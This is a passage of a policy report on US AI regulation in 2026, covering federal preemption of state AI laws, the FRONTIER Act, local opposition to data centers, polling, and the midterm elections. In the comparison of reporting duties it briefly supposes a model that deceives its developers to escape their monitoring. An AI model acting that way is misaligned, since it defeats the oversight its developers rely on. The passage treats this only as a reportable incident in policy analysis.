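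Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that built or used AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. In his order, Trump singled out the act and argued that it might force models to produce false results in order to treat groups alike. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

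Opponents of the Colorado law therefore got much of what they wanted without a precedent that would bind other states. The lawsuits probably helped, but they weren't the only cause. Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it before the Justice Department sued.

### From the 99–1 vote to floor preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models and automated decision systems, and would have put almost nothing in their place. Senators tried tying it to broadband funding and shortening it to five years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, and no comparable ban has passed either chamber since.

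Supporters of preemption tried again in the annual defense bill that autumn, while the White House was drafting its executive order. A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged congressional leaders to reject both. Trump signed the order two weeks later, and it remained in force at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

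On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard" overriding existing and future state AI laws. Congress has not enacted it. That month Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would override some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Blackburn had sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws the year before, so some of the 99 senators who voted for it evidently objected more to that version of preemption than to the idea itself.

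The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft on June 4, 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it offered the states' supporters federal requirements for large frontier developers, which would have had to publish frameworks, report incidents, and hire a licensed outside body, called an independent verification organization, to audit them every six months. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws, whereas FPF expected it to affect them most.

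On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. The sponsors narrowed the bill in response to this and other criticism, and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft. The new version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, supported the new version, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

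The bill has not moved since. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends. On November 19 Trahan published a new outline with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The three December bills would also leave more protective state laws in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves this approach's chances there, but a bill would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

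### Why "generally applicable" is hard to interpret

Nearly every preemption proposal exempts laws of general applicability, meaning laws that apply to everyone and happen to cover AI. A ban on fraud clearly qualifies and SB 53 clearly does not, but many of the laws that matter to AI companies fall in between.

California's privacy law covers many kinds of businesses, but regulations under it include special rules for automated decisions. Those rules could count as part of a general privacy law or as a separate AI law, and Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have overridden some of them. State laws protecting children from harmful chatbots are similarly hard to classify. They regulate the company that offers the chatbot, which sounds like a rule about deployment, but a company may be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock is unsure whether those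 laws would have survived.

Negligence and product liability are general laws, but a court that looks at effects could still treat a verdict under them as a state rule about AI development. This could happen if a jury found a model defective because of how its developer trained it, and the developer could avoid further verdicts only by training it differently. An exemption may not protect such lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car-safety law displaced a lawsuit over a missing airbag, even though the statute contained a clause preserving such claims. The suit conflicted with a federal regulation that deliberately gave carmakers a choice of restraints.

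A court has no obviously right way to decide which state laws federal law overrides. If it considers only a law's wording, a state can rename a training rule as a sales rule, much as California tried to do with its meat regulations. If it considers the law's effects, it may strike down child-safety and privacy laws that Congress intended to keep.

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this by naming the subjects it takes over. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the preemption clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a state could argue that the word "new" in the clause does not cover duties it enacted in 2025. The bill also removes some general law. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), people harmed by a catastrophe could not sue the licensed body that had assessed the model, in state or federal court,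 unless they could prove willful misconduct. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants any federal law to state that it preserves common-law claims and that complying with it gives a company no immunity.

### One developer under three sets of rules

An imaginary developer sells its models in every state. It trained its newest model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and over the past three years it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent more than $10 billion on AI. These figures put it in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. The table compares its duties under the three state safety laws once all of them apply, under the FRONTIER Act with those laws displaced, and under a moratorium like the one the Senate rejected.

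| Duty | State patchwork | Preemption with a strong standard | Preemption with no standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one that covers the topics in each statute | Publish one that meets minimum standards set by the Commerce Department | None |
| Report on each new model | Publish by the day of release | Publish by the day of release | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Report to a new Commerce Department office | None |
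| Outside checks | An independent audit, in Illinois only | An annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed body | None |
| Government power to halt the model | None in these laws | Emergency order for up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million for repeat violations in the others | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | None |

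Intruders could copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without hurting anyone. According to FPF, the state definitions generally require actual harm, so the developer might not have to report the theft to any state. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft alone would be reportable.

State law has the advantage in a different incident, in which a model deceives its developers during ordinary use to escape their monitoring. This points to a much greater risk of catastrophe. Both sets of rules would require a report, but New York and Illinois would receive it within three days, while the June draft allowed 15 days unless someone was in imminent danger. Under the moratorium, the developer could keep both incidents to itself.

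The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If its ban on state rules took effect at signing, those developers could spend most of that year with fewer duties than they have now.

### Three futures

If federal law does not override state AI laws, a developer can follow the strictest state law everywhere, run a separate operation for that state, or stop selling there. A profit-seeking company chooses whichever option costs it least, counting the profit it would lose by leaving. Leaving California or New York is rarely attractive.

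**The strictest large state sets the national rule.** In this future, developers follow one state's AI rule nationwide, without a vote in Congress, because limiting compliance to that state would cost more. Suppose Illinois requires an audit that costs a developer $5 million a year, while building and maintaining a separate model for Illinois would cost $100 million. The developer would keep the same model and controls in every state, so the audit would also benefit people in Ohio. A published safety framework also has national reach, since anyone in the country can read it. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the way carmakers adopted that state's emissions standards elsewhere.

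**Compliance splits by state.** A company can limit a required notice to job applicants in Colorado at little cost, because it knows where its applicants are. Companies can also follow many rules about age checks, labels and disclosures on chatbots only in the states that have them. Americans' protections therefore depend on where they live, and companies pay for lawyers and software to keep track of the rules. Smaller firms that only use AI are affected most, because the frontier safety laws don't apply to them but the consumer laws often do.

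**Neither state nor federal AI rules bind companies.** A moratorium on state laws is the simplest way to reach this outcome. It could also happen less deliberately, if courts suspended the main state laws while Congress remained deadlocked, or if a federal statute displaced them and a later administration declined to enforce it. People could still sue under the common law. *Be It Enacted*, a proposal in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, treats the common law as the main source of accountability for AI and adds a transparency duty for frontier developers. Companies that sell in Europe would also still face the EU's rules, which CSIS finds cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law.

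In the first future, a strong federal standard that displaces state law would let Congress, rather than the strictest state, set the national rule. Floor preemption would set only a federal minimum, so a large state could go further and set the national rule again.

At the end of 2026 the country was in a mixture of the first two futures, with a few states setting the rules for frontier safety while consumer rules varied from place to place. This has little direct effect on the speed of AI development because the state laws do not limit training. It mostly affects regulation and control, especially what governments learn about a model and when. However, the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act could directly affect the speed of development, since it would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing a model or using it internally.

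### The case for one national rule

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework should preempt state law because experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of state laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, each with its own definitions. A large developer can hire people to read them, but a start-up may not be able to. There is also a democratic argument for preemption, because if the strictest large state sets the national rule, people in Ohio live under standards written by legislators they cannot vote out.

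AI companies have also cited competition with China as a reason for federal law to override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that burdensome state laws could benefit China by holding back American developers, and asked for federal relief from them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a milder version of this argument. In his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte promised that clear national rules would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that the country needed both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries.

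The best reply to the patchwork argument is that the frontier safety laws differ little from one another. Their transparency provisions are substantially identical, according to Bullock, and a company that meets New York's deadline and Illinois's audit rule has met most of the other requirements. The laws also exempt nearly all start-ups, few of which could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. State laws vary more on hiring, privacy, chatbots and deepfakes, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place. It would therefore do little about the burden its industry supporters complain about most. Broader preemption would help companies more, but the Senate rejected that version 99–1.

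The China argument is also weak because state requirements such as publishing a safety document and paying for an audit seem unlikely to decide a race when they cost very little compared with a $10 billion budget. The most disruptive American restriction on a frontier model in 2026 came from the federal government, which in June used export controls in a way that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from public use. The China argument can also support regulation, since a single strong federal standard would give companies the certainty they say they need to compete.

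OpenAI seems to have moved in that direction. Its June 2026 blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The company still wanted one rule, but it was now willing to base much of it on state laws.

### The case for letting states act first

The states' supporters point out that Congress has had years to act and has not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, called the June draft a "generational mistake" and said it would turn a floor under AI regulation into a ceiling. State legislators can also point to California's SB 53, which tried out transparency rules that the June draft then adopted almost word for word. CSIS makes a similar argument, and adds that letting state frameworks develop could in theory speed up a national law.

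Bullock thinks the laws states have yet to write matter more than their existing ones. As models improve, he expects states to pass measures from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. A three-year freeze would block those measures during what may be the most important years. State laws are also easier to pass than federal ones, so a 2026 federal framework could stay in place long after it became inadequate.

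The main objection, which Bullock also accepts, is that states can pass such laws but can't administer them well. Illinois's law requires competent auditors but gives no agency explicit power to define competence. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will tend to compete to cause the least trouble. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. A federal department could write detailed standards, license auditors and remove those that approve everything. It would also build expertise that takes years to acquire and that the government may need in an emergency.

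This is a good reason to want a federal regulator, but it doesn't show that federal law must override state law. Under floor preemption, Washington could license auditors while New York kept its 72-hour deadline. It would be hard to decide which law is more protective, though. New York's deadline is shorter, but the FRONTIER Act would count a theft of weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt. A judge could compare the statutes as a whole and strike down one of them, or compare them provision by provision and leave the developer with the strictest part of each. If judges in different circuits chose differently, the same developer could have different duties in New York and California until the Supreme Court took a case.

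## Public opposition to AI companies and data centers

Town councils and county boards already decide where companies can build the data centers that train and run AI models, while judges and legislators argue over who may regulate the models. Several polls in 2026 found that most Americans oppose a new data center near their home, and local governments, voters and two governors acted on that opposition by rejecting, banning or pausing new data centers. So far this has probably reduced AI companies' computing power only slightly, because most of the projects that opponents stopped were years from opening.

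### How residents stop a data center

Data centers need zoning approval, building permits and a great deal of electricity, whereas an AI company can release a model without asking a town council. People who worry about AI therefore have more influence over data centers than over the technology itself. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) uses this difference to explain why the backlash has focused on data centers.

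*How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran 2026) lists electricity bills first among the grievances against data centers. The watchdog for the Mid-Atlantic power grid attributed 70 percent of a recent rise in the region's electricity prices, or $9.3 billion, to demand from data centers. That is roughly $300 to $400 a year per household. Some analysts instead attribute much of the increase to the grid operator's forecasts, which have a poor record. Data centers account for a small share of national water use but can cause serious local problems. In Newton County, Georgia, people living near a Meta data center reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began. Data centers also bring in tax revenue, but towns often give much of it back in tax breaks, and few jobs remain after construction ends.

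Secrecy adds to the anger. Companies often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may hear about a project only when the deal is nearly done. People in Hermantown, Minnesota, learned of a planned Microsoft data center from records showing that city, county and utility officials had discussed it for over a year. The fight then also became about who gets to decide what happens in the town.

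Data Center Watch (2026), a research project of the firm 10a Labs, counted 833 active groups opposing data centers in 49 states by the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months earlier. These groups collect signatures and fill public hearings, and the officials who vote on a project face the same people at the next election. In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, replaced the entire town council after it approved an Amazon data center.

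A local government can refuse to rezone land for a single project, or it can adopt a moratorium, a temporary freeze on permits while officials write new rules. Montgomery County, Maryland, imposed an 18-month freeze on permits for data centers that draw at least 25 megawatts, according to S&P Global (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a count of more than 54 local moratoriums in May. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that some governments were adopting limits before anyone had proposed a project.

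In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. Texas paused permits for large data centers in August, although its governor, Greg Abbott, had earlier called the state "the epicenter of AI development", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*.

Opposition can also delay a project without defeating it. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a campus with its own gas-fired power that Oracle and the developer STACK planned in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. State environmental regulators, facing about 7,155 public comments and a likely change to the application, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months. The State Land Office refused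 to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Oracle switched from turbines to cleaner fuel cells, which still needed the pipeline, and in May federal energy regulators opened a full review of the pipeline's route. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. The federal review contributed to the delay even though President Trump had ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers.

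Developers sometimes respond to local opposition by moving the project. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis, and argues that only a national pause would prevent this.

Other developers promise money or go to court. Google, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies signed a nonbinding White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need. Microsoft also promised to stop accepting local tax breaks. Some companies have begun suing governments that rejected their projects, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

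### What the polls asked

In two surveys that asked the same question, the share of Americans who opposed building new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent that summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Support fell from 21 to 14 percent, and 25 percent chose neither side in the summer survey. That survey covered 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19 and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

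Other pollsters found very different levels of opposition with slightly different questions. The Gallup figures below come from Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), and those from the pollster Milltown come from Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building data centers. The results appear in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

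| Pollster | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Early March | AI data centers in their area | about 70% | 27% |
| Annenberg | February–March | New data centers in their area | 49% | 21% |
| Milltown | Published June 22 | A data center near their home | 34% | 38% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | New data centers in their area | 61% | 14% |
| Public First | August 8–12 | New data centers in their community | 46% | 26% |

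Gallup and Annenberg polled at about the same time in the spring, but their results differ by about 20 points. Nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side, while Annenberg offered a neutral option, which many people chose. Gallup also mentioned AI in its question. Because the measured share of Americans who oppose data centers depends so much on how the question is asked, the change within one series of polls is a better guide than any single figure. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, found a similar rise in its polls, from 42 percent opposed in September 2025 to 51 percent in February and about 70 percent nine months after the first poll, according to Futurism.

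Opinion of AI in general is more negative than positive, but it has hardly changed. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39 percent expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, 18 percent positive, and 35 percent an even mixture. Sixty-eight percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both results were statistically unchanged since the spring. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a poll in which 26 percent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones, but it gives neither the poll's sample nor its date.

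Researchers disagree about whether people who oppose data centers are really objecting to AI. In Public First's poll, Americans favored building more data centers for online banking and video by 42 to 24 percent, but were split on building them to train AI models, with 31 percent in favor and 33 percent against. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but when they considered a data center they judged the whole AI industry.

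Annenberg's results suggest that general dislike of AI did not cause the 12-point rise in opposition to data centers between March and July, because that dislike did not grow too. People who use AI often are more hopeful about it than people who never do, yet 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data center, against 64 percent of non-users. Dislike of AI may well explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses. Personal experience is also unlikely to have caused the rise, because only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home. News of fights in other places and of rising bills seems a more likely cause. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports that expected changes to community life matter more to many people than the bills do.

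### Parties, voters and elites

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that support for AI regulation was strong in all seven countries they surveyed and among the highest in the United States. Their December 2025 survey, run by the firm Dynata, asked 14,239 people, including 2,012 in the United States, how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Support rose with age, education, income and the belief that AI is risky, but did not vary with whether people leaned left or right.

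They also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations, which varied at random in their purpose, who wrote them and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule meant to protect safety than one meant to promote innovation. Americans preferred rules written by government to those written by technology firms. The researchers had predicted that this preference would be stronger on the left, but ideology had no effect on it either.

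That result doesn't prove that American Democrats and Republicans agree. The main analysis pools seven countries, and the researchers measured ideology with questions about economic equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, not party. Annenberg did ask about party, and found that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans opposed local data centers. A July poll by Politico and Public First found a wider gap on data centers. In that poll, 53 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In ITIF's August poll, Republican voters favored building data centers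 to train AI by 46 to 24 percent, while Democratic voters opposed it by 41 to 29.

The parties differ, but mostly in the size of their majorities. The evidence for a split between voters and elites is also mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg compared highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals with everyone else. These elites cared somewhat less about putting safety ahead of innovation, but they were more in favor of having governments, rather than companies, make the rules.

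The split looks clearer if "elites" means officeholders. Governors of both parties courted data centers until recently, but many changed their minds in 2026. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new rules after his Republican opponent accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. In Wyoming, Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban. In *The year tech started losing*, Weigel (2026) sees the same turn in both parties and describes voters who want to slow change.

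Clara Ence Morse of the Washington Post told Desjardins and Anderson of PBS that Republicans talk more about beating China, while Democrats have led the push for bans. She added that neither party had yet settled on a position, so a candidate's view on AI was hard to guess from the rest of their politics.

President Trump still supports building data centers. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would want one in his community. He argues that they bring jobs and help the US compete with China. The China argument may not persuade many people, since Annenberg found that far more Americans expect AI to harm the country's competition with China than to help it (net −38 points). At the end of 2026, AI probably divided voters from the White House and the industry more than it divided Democrats from Republicans. That could change, because voters often follow their party's leader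 and Trump has clearly sided with the industry.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

The measures varied widely in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. Several of the Illinois votes were only advisory. One Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects,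 including data centers.

These places are a poor sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry. But Ohioans in general seem to agree with them. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent supported a temporary ban on new data centers. The votes may matter more as a warning to other officials than for their direct effect on construction, which is probably modest because most of the Ohio places that voted for bans are small and a developer can look for land in the next county.

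### Counting the projects that opponents stopped

Three groups publish regular counts, but they count different things. Data Center Watch counts projects that opposition has delayed as well as those it has blocked. It found at least 48 such projects in 2025, worth $156 billion (Fortune, 2026), and 75 in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $130 billion (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's second-quarter figures.

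Heatmap Pro, the research service of the news site Heatmap, counts only projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. It draws on public records, local news and a continuous survey of officials. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives Heatmap Pro's figures for 2025, and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives those for 2026. Johnson (2026) explains in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* that Relae, a climate company formerly named Carbon Direct, counts projects that stopped because of community opposition.

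| Who counts | What they count | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | January–September 2026 | not given | $260 billion |
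| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | July–September 2026 | not given | about $130 billion |
| Relae | Stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's for the same three months. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment and the figure leaves out some projects that statewide moratoriums have stalled. The trend is also less steady than the headlines suggest. Data Center Watch's figures fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, but Relae found more than twice as many stopped projects in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

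Relae recorded that local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

Comparing the dollar totals with the $785 billion that Moody's expected six large technology companies to invest in 2026 makes the totals look too large. A cancelled campus might have taken five years to build and fill with chips, so its budget doesn't all belong to one year. Some developers also announce projects that they could never have financed. The amount of computing power that arrives late is a more useful measure of how opposition affects the course of AI.

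### How much computing power delays could cost

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose that computing capacity grows by a factor G each year and that a fraction f of all new capacity arrives d years late. The part that arrives on time, 1 − f, is unaffected. The late part is only as large as it should have been d years ago, when capacity was smaller by a factor of Gᵈ. Capacity is therefore 1 − f + f·G⁻ᵈ of what it would have been, which simplifies to:

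1 − f(1 − G⁻ᵈ)

If capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year (G = 2.5) and a fifth of new capacity (f = 0.2) is one year late (d = 1), the country has 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88, or 88 percent, of the capacity it would otherwise have had. At that growth rate, the missing 12 percent takes about 1.7 months to make up.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or d for opposition alone. The table varies them one at a time.

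| Case | G | f | d | Capacity compared with no delay | Months of growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 year | 88% | 1.7 |
| Few projects late | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1 year | 97% | 0.4 |
| Longer delays | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2 years | 83% | 2.4 |
| Half of projects late | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 year | 70% | 4.7 |
| A fifth never built | 2.5 | 0.2 | no end | 80% | 2.9 |
| Slower growth | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 year | 93% | 2.0 |

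Because data center capacity is growing rapidly, the country would be only about three months behind even if a fifth of all new capacity were never built. In *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company is only a few months behind its American rival, so such a delay could erase much of the lead. Over a decade, as in *Plan A*, it would make little difference.

Heatmap counted 25 data center projects that developers cancelled in 2025, which together would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. S&P Global put the power demand of American data centers at 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, up 28 percent, or about 18 gigawatts, from 2025. If all the cancelled projects would otherwise have opened in 2026, their demand would have equaled about a quarter of that increase. A quarter is probably too high for the 2025 cancellations, because the projects would have opened over several years, if at all. The much larger cancellations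 of 2026 could raise the share for later years.

SemiAnalysis offers a more direct measure by tracking individual sites through local filings and satellite images. Over the six months to June 2026, its forecast of year-end North American capacity changed by about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they rent. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents mostly stop projects with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid, and that moratoriums mostly cover places where companies had planned little capacity. When Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, the state had less than 5 megawatts planned.

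SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, but its argument is persuasive for 2026. It is weaker for later years because the firm expects such early projects to open in 2028 or afterwards, so the effect of losing them now would appear then. The analysis also came out before New York and Texas paused permits. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis expects most of those projects never to be built, which would leave developers with plenty of other sites. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* still reported growth despite the moratoriums.

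The formula leaves out several things that could make the true effect smaller or larger:

- Other shortages can cause the same delay. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that as many as half of the data centers due to open worldwide that year might be late, because of power constraints, scarce grid equipment and local opposition, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis thinks that figure far too high. If a site is waiting for a transformer anyway, a county's six-month moratorium may cost nothing.
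- Companies can build abroad. An American developer that moves a campus to another country may lose no computing power at all, but the United States loses some control over where the chips are and whose laws apply to them.
- Opposition can discourage investment, which would lower G itself. If growth fell from 2.5 to 2.3 times a year, capacity after two years would be 15 percent lower, and the gap would keep widening. In the basic example it stays at 12 percent. Brookings raises this risk, because technology companies have based their spending on rapid growth in the use of AI.
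- A late building can open with newer, faster chips than its owner first planned to install, which would recover some of the loss.

The model also treats all computing power alike. A company short of capacity could protect its research by cutting back on services to customers, and its most advanced AI models would then arrive almost on time. A delay to one very large campus meant for training could instead set back those models more than customer services.

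### Whether the backlash becomes national

Chris McGuire thinks the larger danger is political, and he expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He reasons that if the capabilities of leading models keep doubling every four months, they will double eight times by that election, making the best models about 250 times as capable. He expects this to put some people out of work and to make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. He also warns that AI makes it cheap for the government to track citizens through data it buys.

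At that point voters who already dislike AI would have personal reasons to demand action. McGuire thinks neither the current near-absence of federal regulation nor a drastic pause is politically sustainable. He argues that the longer Congress waits, the more pressure builds and the more likely politicians are to respond to a crisis with a "hastily designed reaction". Such rules could fail to protect people and seriously damage American companies. He recommends acting early, with government safety tests before release, help for displaced workers, and tighter controls on technology that China could use.

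There are good reasons to doubt that public opposition will constrain AI companies much. McGuire himself notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest list of the issues voters consider most important. People can tell pollsters they dislike AI and still vote on prices or immigration. *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, concludes that resistance is "highly regionalized and manageable" for companies that negotiate patiently, though it accepts that opposition affects schedules and costs. Companies can also resolve some local complaints by paying for power lines. Although 68 percent of Americans wanted more regulation in both of Annenberg's surveys, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December.

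The fight over data centers supports part of McGuire's argument. Texas went from courting the industry to pausing permits in about a year, during an election campaign and without any disaster. Opinion on a technology can also change suddenly after an accident. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where dramatic events have strongly affected public views on regulation. If a serious AI incident happened while tens of millions of people were angry about their electricity bills, politicians would already have an audience for tough measures.

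The response to an AI incident might have little to do with the incident itself. Since 2025, much of the public's frustration with AI has focused on land use, which local officials control. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to new AI data centers until Congress passes protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Few people expected it to pass, but in November the planning news site Planetizen reported that some leading House Democrats were also urging a national moratorium. A national halt would slow the growth of computing power far more than local bans do, because developers could not simply build in another county. It would not require companies to test the models they train in existing data centers.

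## Elections, changes of government and disputed results

A national halt on data centers would need majorities in both chambers and, in practice, a president willing to sign it. Elections can change both. A new majority in Congress picks different bills and hearings, and a new president can cancel most of the last one's orders. If the losing side disputes a presidential result, it may be unclear for weeks who will take office in January. The United States got a new president in January 2025 and a new majority in November 2026. Its last disputed presidential election, in 2020, came two years before the release of ChatGPT.

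### The November 2026 midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). Mesa (2026) reported the next morning, in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, that they had flipped seven Republican Senate seats to reach at least 54. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, later said the total could reach 56.

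Democrats did not win mainly because of AI, which was rarely the main issue of the campaign, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). But party leaders quickly announced plans for bills that would protect households from electricity costs tied to data centers, require independent testing of advanced models, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer named energy costs as a priority, and Lori Trahan's office promised bills on testing and liability. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI companies. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants one large data center bill covering electricity costs, water use and secrecy, Broadband Breakfast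 reported.

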